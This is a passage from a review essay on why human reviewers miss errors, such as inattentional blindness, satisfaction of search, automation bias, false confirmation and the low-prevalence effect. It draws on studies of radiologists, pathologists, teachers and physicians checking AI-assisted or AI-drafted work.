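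Each of these failures needs a different remedy. If radiologists see the line but are too cautious to mention it, a hospital can change its instructions or reduce the consequences of false alarms. If they forget it, they could note each finding as soon as they see it. If they only ever saw a smudge, neither remedy helps, and they need clearer images or a better way of searching them. As evidence that forgetting is possible, Nartker and colleagues cite a driving-simulator study in which drivers sometimes failed to report a motorcycle they had looked at. The more they had moved their heads since looking at it, the more often they failed to report it.

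The same four researchers later ran five online experiments, with about 25,000 participants, to test whether people who say they noticed nothing really saw nothing (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025, *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*). In the first, people judged which arm of a briefly displayed cross was longer, and on the last trial a red line also appeared at one side. Of 374 people, 107 (29%) said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told these 107 people about the line and asked which side it had been on. Of them, 64% answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

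Participants were also reluctant to say they had noticed something. In the fifth experiment, a coloured shape crossed the screen for five seconds while people counted how often white squares bounced off the edges. When the shape appeared, 71% said they had noticed something new, compared with 7% when it didn't. These rates give a criterion of 0.45, which means the participants were less reluctant than the experts in Dong and colleagues' study.

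Some of what researchers call blindness is therefore caution, though it is less clear how much. One of the paper's referees, whose objections eLife published alongside it, estimated the size of the effect. Of the 107 people in the first experiment who said they had noticed nothing, 68 chose the right side and 39 the wrong one. If 39 of the 68 were right by luck, only 29 had seen the line, which would lower the rate of blindness from 29% to 21%. The referee calculated that the overestimate ranged from about 1 to 8 percentage points across the five experiments. Nartker and colleagues reject this calculation because it assumes that people either see a thing or don't, whereas they think awareness comes in degrees.

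Another referee suggested that subliminal priming, in which something people are unaware of influences their guesses, could explain the correct answers. Nartker and colleagues acknowledge that their data could reflect unconscious processing, but they think some awareness is more likely.

The practical benefit for a reviewer looks small under either interpretation. In the fifth experiment, the people who denied noticing the shape had a sensitivity of 0.12 for its colour and 0.23 for its form. With no bias towards either answer, they would be right about 52% of the time on colour and 55% on form. They also knew by then that the question was about an extra object. Reviewers might report more if asked a specific question, such as "Is there air at the edge of the left lung?", than if asked "Anything unusual?", but somebody would have to know which specific question to ask.

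### Oddness and what the reader is looking for

Most radiologists missed the gorilla in the lung scan, even though it was so out of place. Readers can notice that something is odd only after they have processed it far enough to recognise it. The same applies to text, since a quarter of the doctors in Kates and colleagues' study did not mark the *Doctor Who* line.

What the reader is looking for seems to matter more. In their fourth experiment, Nartker and colleagues had people count the bounces of either black or white squares while an extra black or white shape crossed the screen. When the shape was the colour people were following, 29% missed it, compared with 87% when it was the other colour, though the shape was equally new in both cases.

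Computer aids can change what people look for. In an experiment by Dixon and colleagues that Hults and colleagues review, surgeons and trainees steered a camera to a target inside a model of a body. Some saw ordinary video, and others saw video with nearby structures outlined. The outlines made their steering more accurate. But only 1 of the 15 people with the outlines noticed a stray screw or a displaced optic nerve, compared with 12 of the 17 with ordinary video. A later experiment with surgical video found no such effect. Its participants watched without handling the camera, so they may have had more attention to spare.

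An AI report may also direct attention, although none of these experiments tested one. If a report invents a pneumothorax, it names what the radiologist should look for, much as the list named the breast tumour. Without that prompt, a radiologist reading a report that omits a real pneumothorax could check every sentence against the film, find each one correct, and never examine the edge of the lung.

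## Why readers stop searching after the first finding

A radiologist who finds one abnormality on a film becomes more likely to miss a second. Radiologists call this "satisfaction of search", because in the 1960s they assumed that a reader who had found something was satisfied and stopped looking. Psychologists prefer "subsequent search misses", which doesn't imply that explanation. A review of both fields, *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021), cites an estimate that such misses account for up to a third of certain kinds of radiological error.

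An AI draft can describe one finding correctly and omit a second. The CXR-LLaVA report, for example, described the fluid around the lung but not the pneumothorax. After confirming the fluid, a radiologist checking that draft may stop looking and miss the pneumothorax.

### Measuring the effect

Readers may miss a second lesion because it is harder to see than the first. To rule this out, researchers compare how often readers report the same lesion in two versions of one image. Kevin Berbaum and his colleagues set the standard method in the 1990s, when they took chest films that showed a real abnormality and added a simulated nodule to copies of them. If radiologists report the real abnormality less often on the copies, the added nodule must be the cause.

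Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*, used computer-generated breast images with one or two lesions. People found 52.2% of lesions that were alone in the image, but only 29.6% of the same lesions when they had already found another. The drop was about as large for 34 radiologists and trainees as for 42 students with no medical training. The task was hard and somewhat artificial because nobody could zoom in, and both groups often clicked on healthy tissue.

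Radiologists may also change how readily they report abnormalities. In Berbaum's early studies, radiologists caught fewer of the real abnormalities when a nodule was added, but false alarms stayed about the same. In later studies with digital chest images, false alarms fell too, which suggests that part of the later effect came from radiologists needing stronger evidence before reporting an abnormality.

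### Three explanations

The original explanation is early stopping. The reader's job is to tell abnormal films from normal ones, and one abnormality settles that.

A second explanation is that the first finding biases the search toward similar things. A reader who has found a nodule looks for more things like it and misses a fracture. In a simulated baggage check with close to 100 kinds of forbidden item, people missed fewer second items when these resembled the first, and fewest when the two were identical. They still missed some identical items, so this bias can't be the whole explanation. In the virtual mammograms, students found 36.7% of second lesions of the same type as the first and 18.9% of those of a different type, but experienced readers found about the same share of each (29.4% and 29.8%). Both groups found matching lesions faster.

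According to the third explanation, the first finding uses up attention or working memory that the reader needs to find the second. When experimenters removed each target from the screen as soon as someone found it, people missed fewer of the remaining targets. People are also more likely to miss a second target if they look at it within about half a second of looking at the first, when they are presumably still processing the first one.

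These explanations are compatible. In their 2021 review, Adamo and colleagues try to combine them by proposing that people hold the first target in working memory as a template for what to look for next. The template takes up capacity and steers attention towards similar things. It also fades with time, which would explain why people who search for longer find more.

### Timing and gaze

Timing and eye-tracking studies gave evidence against the first explanation for these misses, which was that readers stop searching too early. In 1991 Berbaum's group found that radiologists spent about as long on films with an added nodule as on films without one, even though they missed more of the real abnormalities. In 1998 the group tracked radiologists' eyes and found that they looked at the real abnormality for just as long when the nodule was there. Another group, led by Samuel, found that radiologists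 had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed, so they can't have missed those by stopping before they reached them. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, concluded from Berbaum's work that early stopping was wrong as a general account, though he allowed that it contributed to some misses.

Total reading time is a poor test of whether readers stop searching early, because it includes the time they spend examining the first finding. In a 2013 study of chest CT scans by Berbaum's group, adding a nodule led radiologists to spend 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained it and 12 seconds less on all the others. The total hardly changed, which hid the shorter search of the other slices. Most of these readers were still in training, so more experienced radiologists might behave differently.

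Samuel's group also found shorter reading times for films with two abnormalities, but it limited readers to 30 seconds per film, and they ran out of time on more than 80% of them. In laboratory searches for a letter T among Ls, people rarely stopped immediately after finding the first T. Those who stopped sooner missed more Ts, even after the researchers accounted for how well each person could sustain attention. Adamo and colleagues' review therefore found only mixed support for early stopping.

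### Ghosts in the forest

In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) designed a task to measure search time separately. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of dense forest and jungle, which they considered more like a mammogram than a screen of separate letters is. An algorithm placed obvious faces where they stood out from the background and faint faces where they blended in. Each test scene came in three versions, with an obvious face, a faint face or both, and each participant saw only one version. Other scenes had one obvious face or none.

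Participants clicked on each face they found, answered a few questions about it and went on searching until they chose to end the trial. They had an average of 30 seconds per scene. Sixty lay people did the full task online, and 18 radiologists did a shorter version at a conference in Vienna.

| | Lay participants | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious face found when alone | 95.0% | 96.3% |
| Faint face found when alone | 58.3% | 68.5% |
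| Faint face found when an obvious face was also present | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Average time before giving up, having missed a lone faint face | 16.5 s | 31.9 s |
| Average time before giving up, having found only the obvious face of two | 12.8 s | 21.2 s |

Both the lay participants and the radiologists stopped searching sooner when they had already found a face. The lay participants' times exclude the time they spent answering questions. A programming error made it impossible to exclude that time for the radiologists, and Hollingworth and colleagues estimate that only about 17.5 of their 21.2 seconds were spent searching.

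Counting only the trials in which people found the obvious face first exaggerates the effect. Suppose finding the obvious face didn't make people any more likely to miss the faint one. In 100 scenes with two faces, lay participants would then find about 58 of the faint ones, as they do when the faint face is alone, and miss 42. In roughly 7 of the 58, they would happen to find the faint face first, and the analysis would drop those scenes. That would leave 51 finds and 42 misses, a detection rate of about 55%. The actual rate was 46.2%, so the correction reduces the effect to about 9 percentage points. For the radiologists, the corrected expected rate was 66.3% and the actual rate was 47.4%.

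The lay participants also varied widely in how long they kept searching. In scenes with only an obvious face, each person's average search time after reporting it ranged from 2.4 to 21.2 seconds. People who searched longer in those scenes found more faint faces in the two-face scenes (a correlation of 0.54). An obvious face also reduced their detection of faint faces by less, but this correlation was weaker, at −0.32, so search time accounted for about a tenth of the variation in this effect between people.

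Hollingworth and colleagues conclude that early stopping was a substantial cause of the misses. Their results make early stopping much harder to dismiss, but it is hard to tell how much it contributed, because they never made anyone search for longer and people who persist may also be more careful in other ways. The experiment with radiologists had well under the 40 participants the researchers had calculated they needed, and the radiologists were looking for faces, not disease. Hollingworth and colleagues accept that tuning and depleted attention may contribute too.

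They also suggest that earlier experiments found less early stopping because people checking separate letters can tell when they have looked at them all. The decision to stop matters more when people are looking for a camouflaged face, because they can't be sure they have finished. A radiologist looking for a faint pneumothorax is in much the same position.

Stopping early may be partly sensible. Each lay participant saw 36 scenes with an obvious face, 12 of which also had a faint one, and 24 scenes without an obvious face, 12 of which had a faint one. Searching further was therefore less likely to reveal a faint face after participants had found an obvious one (one chance in three) than when there was no obvious face (one in two). Participants weren't told these odds, but they may have developed a rough sense of them. Wolfe makes a similar point about berry picking, where it is better to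 leave a bush before it is bare, but a radiologist who follows the same rule could miss a cancer.

### Whether an AI mark acts as the first finding

*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) describes a hypothetical radiologist whose AI system flags a suspicious lesion in one breast. The radiologist agrees, stops searching and misses a small cluster of calcium deposits in the other breast. To confirm this effect, researchers would need to show that a correct mark on one lesion makes readers miss another.

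Some fairly direct evidence comes from older detection software, which marks suspicious areas on an image. The 2021 review describes a study by Berbaum's group in which radiologists showed the same satisfaction-of-search effect on marked films as on plain ones, though the review also cites a later study as a possible exception.

Wrong marks do clearer harm. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found that people were more likely to misjudge a mass when it lay outside the software's mark. But a reader who follows a mark on healthy tissue hasn't found anything, so this is different from stopping after a genuine finding.

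Eye tracking can show whether marks change how readers search the unmarked parts of an image, and the results conflict. Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, compared how 12 radiologists read mammograms with and without AI. With AI, they looked at the cancers for longer (5.4 seconds against 4.4), but their gaze covered less of the breast (9.5% of its area against 11.1%). Coverage fell for 10 of the 12. Average reading time was about the same. Berbaum's CT result was similar, with readers spending more time on the nodule and less on the rest of the scan. Yet the radiologists in Gommers performed better overall with AI, so looking at less of the breast didn't obviously hurt their performance. They may have skipped areas that didn't need a second look.

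Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, found instead that radiologists kept searching chest X-rays after reaching a correctly marked nodule. Three radiologists read films with boxes around suspected nodules, then read the same films without boxes at least two weeks later. With correct boxes, the radiologists reached the nodule sooner, but spent 4.9 seconds longer on each film and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs than without them.

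The order of the sessions may explain some of this, since all three readers saw the boxes in the first session and may have been quicker in the second. Matsumoto and colleagues had also told them that the boxes would miss a fifth of lesions, which gave them a good reason to keep searching. And each film in the comparison had only one lesion, so there was no second one to miss. Still, AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) reports that marks also lengthened reading in an earlier eye-tracking study of bowel scans, so they don't always cut a search short.

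Readers also look slightly less when the AI has missed a cancer. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues had ten breast-screening readers in Britain read 60 cases unaided and again with AI six weeks later. The median reader caught 71% of the cancers the AI missed when reading unaided but only 39% with AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Their eyes settled on a spot 0.44 times per second, down from 0.47, and each pause was about 0.02 seconds shorter. Such small changes in gaze seem unlikely to explain so large a drop in detection. Most of the drop probably came from readers accepting the AI's judgement, which is automation bias rather than satisfaction of search.

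For written drafts, the argument rests on analogy. A draft that correctly reports fluid around the lung might end the radiologist's search, as a first find does. But if describing the fluid normally uses up attention, a draft that already describes it could instead help the radiologist look elsewhere. Removing a found target from the screen similarly helped people find the next one. Researchers could test this by giving radiologists the same film with two abnormalities and varying whether the draft mentions the obvious one, the faint one or neither. A draft that calls the whole chest normal reports no first finding, so if it ends the search, it must do so for another reason.

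### AI from the start or after an unaided look

If marks pull attention away from the rest of the image, showing them later should help. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested this with people who had no training in reading mammograms. They searched real mammograms, one in ten of which had a cancerous mass edited into it. When participants saw the software's marks only after searching, they missed fewer masses than when the marks were there from the start, without raising more false alarms. In a separate experiment, participants who could choose whether to see the marks after searching asked for them on only 34% of images.

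Knowing that software will mark the image afterwards may weaken a reader's first search. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, also tested non-experts. According to Kunar, participants covered less of the image in their first look when they knew the software would check it afterwards than when they had no software.

Gommers found no benefit from delaying the AI's marks for radiologists. Nine radiologists read 150 mammograms without AI, with all the AI's marks visible from the start, and with the marks hidden until they clicked a button. Their overall accuracy was almost identical in the two AI conditions, and when the AI was wrong, they were less accurate in both than when reading without it. But even with the marks hidden, the screen immediately showed the AI's overall rating of how suspicious the mammogram was, so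 the radiologists did not get a fully unaided first look. A low rating could have led them to think there was little to search for.

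## Automation bias, complacency and false confirmation

Automation bias is giving a machine's output more weight than the other available evidence warrants. For example, a low AI rating can mislead even a radiologist who searches the whole image, because it gives them a reason to dismiss something they have seen. In an error of omission, the person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a radiologist misses a pneumothorax that the software left unmarked. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong recommendation, as when a radiologist reports a pneumothorax that the software marked by mistake. Written drafts blur the distinction, because a radiologist who signs a draft that wrongly states "no pneumothorax" makes both errors at once.

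Complacency means monitoring a usually reliable machine less closely than the task requires. A radiologist who has signed five hundred good drafts may glance at the next film for only two seconds, which is complacent even if the draft turns out to be right.

Anchoring pulls a person's estimate towards a figure they have already seen, whether a person or a machine produced it. If a draft gives a nodule's size as 9 mm, a radiologist may measure it as closer to 9 mm than they otherwise would. Confirmation bias leads people to seek out and favour evidence for what they already believe. A radiologist who already thinks a chest is normal will accept a normal draft more readily than one who suspects a pneumothorax.

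A reviewer's final answer rarely shows whether automation bias, anchoring, confirmation bias or complacency influenced it. An experimenter can separate automation bias from anchoring by attributing the same advice to a machine in some trials and to a person in others. They can detect confirmation bias by recording the reviewer's own answer before showing the advice. To detect complacency, they need a record of what the reviewer checked.

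### Looking at the evidence without using it

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias together. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for their attention. It affected both experts and novices, and practice alone did not remove it.

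Automation bias and complacency can both be explained largely by attention. When a machine is usually right and the workload is heavy, people shift their attention away from the raw data behind its output, so they check less of the data or check it less attentively. This rarely has bad consequences because the machine is usually right, so the habit grows until a failure interrupts it.

Inattentive checking is harder to detect than a skipped check. In process-control simulations, some people who followed an automated aid's wrong diagnosis had called up all the readings they needed to see that it was wrong. A hospital therefore can't assume that a radiologist who opened a film examined it attentively.

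People may accept an AI error because they didn't pay attention to the contradicting figure, or because they read it correctly but trusted the machine more. A log of which readings they opened can't distinguish these explanations, but asking them afterwards what the readings showed would help.

### When the AI repeats the reviewer's mistake

Confirmation bias and automation bias can both lead a reviewer to accept the same wrong answer. In his thesis, *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, Rosenbacke (2025) calls the result "false confirmation" when a doctor makes a mistake and keeps it because the AI's advice contains the same mistake. He classifies errors by whether the doctor's first answer and the AI's advice were right.

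| | AI advice right | AI advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right at first** | True confirmation error, if the doctor switches to a wrong answer anyway | False conflict error, if the doctor gives way |
| **Doctor wrong at first** | True conflict error, if the doctor doesn't give way | False confirmation error, if the doctor keeps the wrong answer |

The true confirmation error is a later addition, from *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* (2024).

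Research on false confirmation comes closest to directly studying errors that match expectations, because the doctor's first answer records what they expected and the AI's error matches it.

Rosenbacke asked 11 physicians to diagnose recurrent ear infections in children, first alone, then with AI advice, and finally with that advice and an explanation. More than two-thirds of the errors in their 330 diagnoses were false confirmations. Physicians almost never changed a wrong diagnosis that the AI had endorsed.

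In every false confirmation, the physician was wrong before seeing any advice, so the two-thirds figure doesn't mean that the AI caused those errors. To show that the advice entrenched the mistake, a study would need a comparison group of physicians who reconsidered their answers without advice. Some of them would probably change their minds, since people revise their answers even without a good reason. In the skin-cancer data that the reply discusses, true confirmation errors occurred in 3.9% of cases.

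It is also reasonable to be more confident when a second opinion agrees, but how much more depends on whether the two opinions tend to be wrong about the same cases. Suppose a doctor and an AI system each get 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in 4% of cases and both are right in 64%, so when they agree, the chance of error is 4 in 68, or about 6%. If they tend to make mistakes on the same cases, both might be wrong in 12% and right in 72%, which raises the chance of error to 12 in 84, or about 14%. Such overlap is plausible because these models learn from the reports of similar doctors.

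*AI and XAI second opinion* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) relates false confirmation to a dispute in medical ethics. Kempt and Nagel propose using AI as a second opinion and consulting another doctor only if the AI's conclusion differs significantly from the first doctor's. Under that rule, nobody would recheck a false confirmation. Jongsma and Sand want a second human opinion whether or not the AI agrees.

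### Estimating tumour cells with and without AI

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) tested for false confirmation in pathology. They took the term from Rosenbacke, though later work sometimes credits them with it. Their 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample has too few tumour cells. Pathologists usually estimate it by eye, and they often disagree.

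Each participant judged 20 images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with estimates from a working AI model. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

The main analysis covered cases in which the participant's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final answer were all too high or all too low, and the final answer was off by more than five percentage points. For each additional point between the two estimates, the final answer was about 0.61 points further from the AI's estimate.

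On its own, this isn't evidence of confirmation bias. Suppose a pathologist always gives the AI's estimate a weight of 39% and their own a weight of 61%. If their own estimate is 40% and the AI's is 60%, they will settle on about 48%, 12 points from the AI's figure. If the AI's is 80%, they will settle on about 56%, 24 points away. The slope of the final gap against the initial gap is 0.61, even though the pathologist gives all advice the same weight.

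Rosbach and colleagues recognised this problem and, in a second analysis, estimated the weights separately for AI advice close to the first estimate and advice further from it.

| | AI within 15 points of first estimate | AI more than 15 points away |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 78 | 139 |
| Weight on own first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight on AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average confidence in final answer (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

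Participants seemed to give the AI more weight, and were more confident, when its estimate was close to their own mistaken one. But the two groups of cases are not fully comparable, because only the close cases had to have human and AI errors in the same direction. Estimates within 15 points of each other also tend to rise and fall together from image to image, which makes their weights hard to separate. The difference between the groups was smaller (0.55 against 0.49) on a simpler measure, the share of the gap that people moved from their own estimate towards the AI's.

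No one repeated the task without AI. Few people would remember a percentage for two weeks, so the AI's answer probably matched how participants tend to see such tissue. They might have given a similar wrong answer the second time even without AI.

Rosbach and colleagues expected pathologists under time pressure to rely more on their own beliefs and so show more confirmation bias. Instead, the slope fell from 0.65 without the countdown to 0.56 with it, while the average movement towards the AI's estimate rose from 0.49 to 0.55. They suggest that automation bias dominates under time pressure, and people follow the AI whether or not it agrees with them.

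The increased reliance on AI and the reduced confirmation bias may be the same effect measured twice. If pathologists give AI advice a fixed weight, a slope of 0.65 means a weight of 35% and a slope of 0.56 means 44%. Giving all AI advice more weight would therefore lower the slope even if confirmation bias did not change. The second analysis could have tested this, but Rosbach and colleagues did not run it separately for hurried and unhurried judgements. The study is therefore better evidence that hurry increases reliance on AI than that it reduces confirmation bias.

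In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) tested 81 members of the public, who read descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses, and heard a scripted AI voice agree or disagree. Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials after disagreement and 1.2% after agreement. Agreement gives people no reason to switch, so this gap is not in itself a bias, and the frequent changes after disagreement show that participants did not hold rigidly to their beliefs. But they also decided faster and became more confident after agreement, although the script agreed or disagreed regardless of whether the diagnosis was right.

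### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

To test whether people defer to a machine as such, an experiment must hold the advice constant and change only its source. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a score of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI grader, and then gave their own score. A list showed which of the five parts of the answer were correct. Some teachers saw an answer with four correct parts, so the fair score was 8 and the suggested 5 was too harsh. Others saw an answer with only one correct part, so the fair score was 2 and the suggested 5 was too lenient.

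The researchers measured what they call the grading fairness gap, the distance between the teacher's score and the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3.

| Average gap | Score attributed to a colleague | Score attributed to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested score too harsh | 1.386 | 1.586 |
| Suggested score too lenient | 1.942 | 1.818 |

When the score was too harsh, teachers left a larger gap if it was labeled as AI-generated. The unadjusted difference is 0.200 points, or 14%. Adjusting for the teachers' subjects, counties and backgrounds raises it to 0.302 points, or the 22% that the paper reports.

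When the score was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference. The margin of error (−0.63 to 0.41) was wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh scores, but a combined analysis found that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient scores. Under both labels, teachers left larger gaps when the score was too lenient than when it was too harsh.

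Press coverage sometimes omits this condition. Monash University's headline, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, applies the result to AI errors in general, whereas Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, limits it to harsh errors.

It is unclear why harshness matters. Megalokonomou suggests in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people take strictness as a sign of competence, but the paper's support for this is weak. Its statistical analysis attributes most of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as more able than a colleague, yet teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague for both harsh and lenient scores. They also gave these ratings after grading, so they may have been justifying their grading.

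Teachers could work out the right score by counting, so the wrong score was at most a weak example of an error that matches expectations. The experiment shows that people can leave an error partly uncorrected even when the evidence against it is visible and easy to use. If the work were ambiguous, they might defer more, or they might rely more on their own judgement.

### Doctors who acted on a false label

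Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, ran two online experiments to test whether physicians learn from experience that an AI system is wrong. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each one, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

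The patients' labels were unrelated to their recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
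|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own decisions helped make the labels look right. At these treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of the first group received a drug that worked. A physician who compared overall recovery rates would conclude that the AI had classified the patients well. To find the error, the physician would have to compare recovery rates among only the treated patients in each group.

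This can't explain the high ratings in the second experiment, in which 70% of both groups recovered. Vinas and colleagues attribute those ratings to an illusion of causality. People who often give a treatment and often see patients recover credit the treatment, even though untreated patients recover just as often.

Physicians could reasonably trust the labels at first, since they had no other information about the patients and nobody had told them that the system might be unreliable. Their mistake was to keep trusting the labels after 60 outcomes. In the first experiment, their attitudes to AI did not predict how often they gave the drug. Vinas and colleagues did not include a group that saw human labels or a group that saw no labels, so they can't say how much of the effect came from the AI. Participants in their earlier study of the general public made the same mistake, though that study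 did not present the classification as the work of an AI.

### When people reject the machine's advice

People also ignore machines that are right. For example, an operator who has checked many false alarms may ignore a real one. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, call over-reliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse", and they name false alarms as a common cause of disuse.

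People also distrust AI advice that conflicts with what they believe they know. Rosbach and colleagues describe an earlier study in which teachers resisted AI recommendations that contradicted their view of their own students. In another, psychologists who considered themselves more expert were more sceptical of AI advice that differed from their own opinion.

What people are told about a system's accuracy also affects how often it misleads them. In an image-classification task in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), participants told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time made errors on 13% of the images where it tended to mislead people. Those given the equivalent statement that it was right 80% of the time made errors on 20% of these images, and those told nothing made errors on 29%.

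People are more likely to over-rely on AI when they are short of time, have other work competing for their attention, or have little else to go on. The same person can also distrust it. A radiologist may dismiss a correct AI finding because it is surprising and accept a wrong one because it is expected. Distrust triggered by surprise doesn't help reviewers catch errors that match their expectations.

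### How much of the problem needs a machine

In the grading experiment, teachers left an average gap of 1.386 points when they thought a colleague had given the harsh score, and the AI label added 0.302. About four-fifths of the total gap under the AI label was therefore also present without it. Goulas and colleagues did not test teachers who saw no suggested score, so some of the gap may reflect disagreement among teachers about what such work deserves rather than the influence of advice.

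False confirmation can also come from other people. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues review earlier experiments in which people became more confident when another person's estimate was close to their own, and trusted a consensus even when the agreeing opinions were redundant. In one experiment, participants who took advice into account used it in much the same way whether they thought it came from an AI or from their peers.

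Machine advice may therefore differ from human advice more in the advice itself than in how people respond to it. A machine that is right for months gives people a reason to stop checking closely. If many hospitals use the same model, it can also repeat one mistake to thousands of doctors, many of whom are inclined to make it themselves. Human colleagues share blind spots too, but they vary more from one another than copies of one model do.

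## Rare errors and tired reviewers

A reliable AI system makes few errors, so a reviewer may check its work for hours without finding one. If the reviewer then misses an error, it is hard to tell whether the cause was the rarity of errors or the reviewer's tiredness or boredom. Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) studied rarity and time on task in one experiment, which Klein and Feltmate (2025) describe in *The vigilance decrement*. Every two seconds, people saw a row of six disks and had to report when one was slightly larger than the rest. Depending on the condition, 2% to 36% of trials had a larger disk. When large disks were rarer, people reported a smaller share of them but also raised fewer false alarms. As the session went on, people became slightly more reluctant to report a large disk, especially when large disks were rare. Their ability to tell large disks from the others did not change.

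### Missing what seldom appears

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 by asking untrained people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

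Professionals show the effect too. Wolfe describes adding 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, to a hospital's normal screening work over many months with two colleagues. In ordinary screening, three or four women in a thousand have cancer. Radiologists missed about 30% of the added cancers, more than double the rate when they read the same 100 mammograms as a separate set. Wolfe suggests that rarity might cause perhaps half of the errors in screening. That may be too high, because the clinic and the experiment differ in more than how rare cancer is. He reports similar effects in specialists who read cervical cancer tests and in newly trained airport screeners.

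People also miss a particular kind of target more often when it is very rare. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An AI system might therefore make enough mistakes overall to keep a radiologist alert, but omit a pneumothorax so rarely that the radiologist stops looking for one.

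Experiments on AI errors usually make the errors common. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study of coding agents, four of each participant's six tasks contained a defect. Participants might have caught even fewer of the silent defects if most of the code had been correct.

### What an ideal reviewer would miss

A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should demand more evidence when errors are rare. Signal detection theory gives the best criterion as

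c = ln[(1 − p) / (p × k)] / d′

where p is the share of outputs that are wrong, k is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, and d′ is the reviewer's sensitivity. The share of errors caught is then the proportion of the normal curve that lies below d′/2 − c.

A reviewer who has a sensitivity of 2 and considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad does best with a criterion of 0 when half of the outputs are wrong, and catches 84% of the errors. When 2% are wrong, the best criterion rises to ln(49)/2, or about 1.95, and the reviewer catches only about 17%. The table applies the formula to 1,000 outputs.

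| Outputs that are wrong | Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Errors caught | Correct outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Equal | 421 (84%) | 79 |
| 20 | Equal | 3 (17%) | 2 |
| 20 | 10 times | 12 (58%) | 36 |
| 20 | 49 times | 17 (84%) | 155 |

If there are 20 errors and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the strict reviewer makes about 18 mistakes, nearly all of them misses. A reviewer who kept the criterion at 0 would make about 159, nearly all of them false alarms. So a reviewer who misses most rare errors isn't necessarily careless. But the strict criterion is the wrong policy when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as in cancer screening. Changing the criterion alone to bring the catch rate back to 84% would be the best policy only if a miss were 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

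The other way to get a reviewer to flag outputs more readily is to make errors more common, for instance by planting known errors among the real outputs.

### Stricter judgement, shorter searches and wandering minds

People need more evidence before they report a target when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity raised this criterion by 1.80 standard deviations, a very large effect, but had no reliable influence on sensitivity. Expertise made no reliable difference. The true effect may be smaller, since small studies tended to report larger shifts, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible results came with enough data to include.

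Quitting a search early can also raise the measured criterion. Someone who searches only half of an image misses any target in the other half but also raises no false alarms there. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate both fall, as they would if the person searched the whole image but required more evidence before reporting a target.

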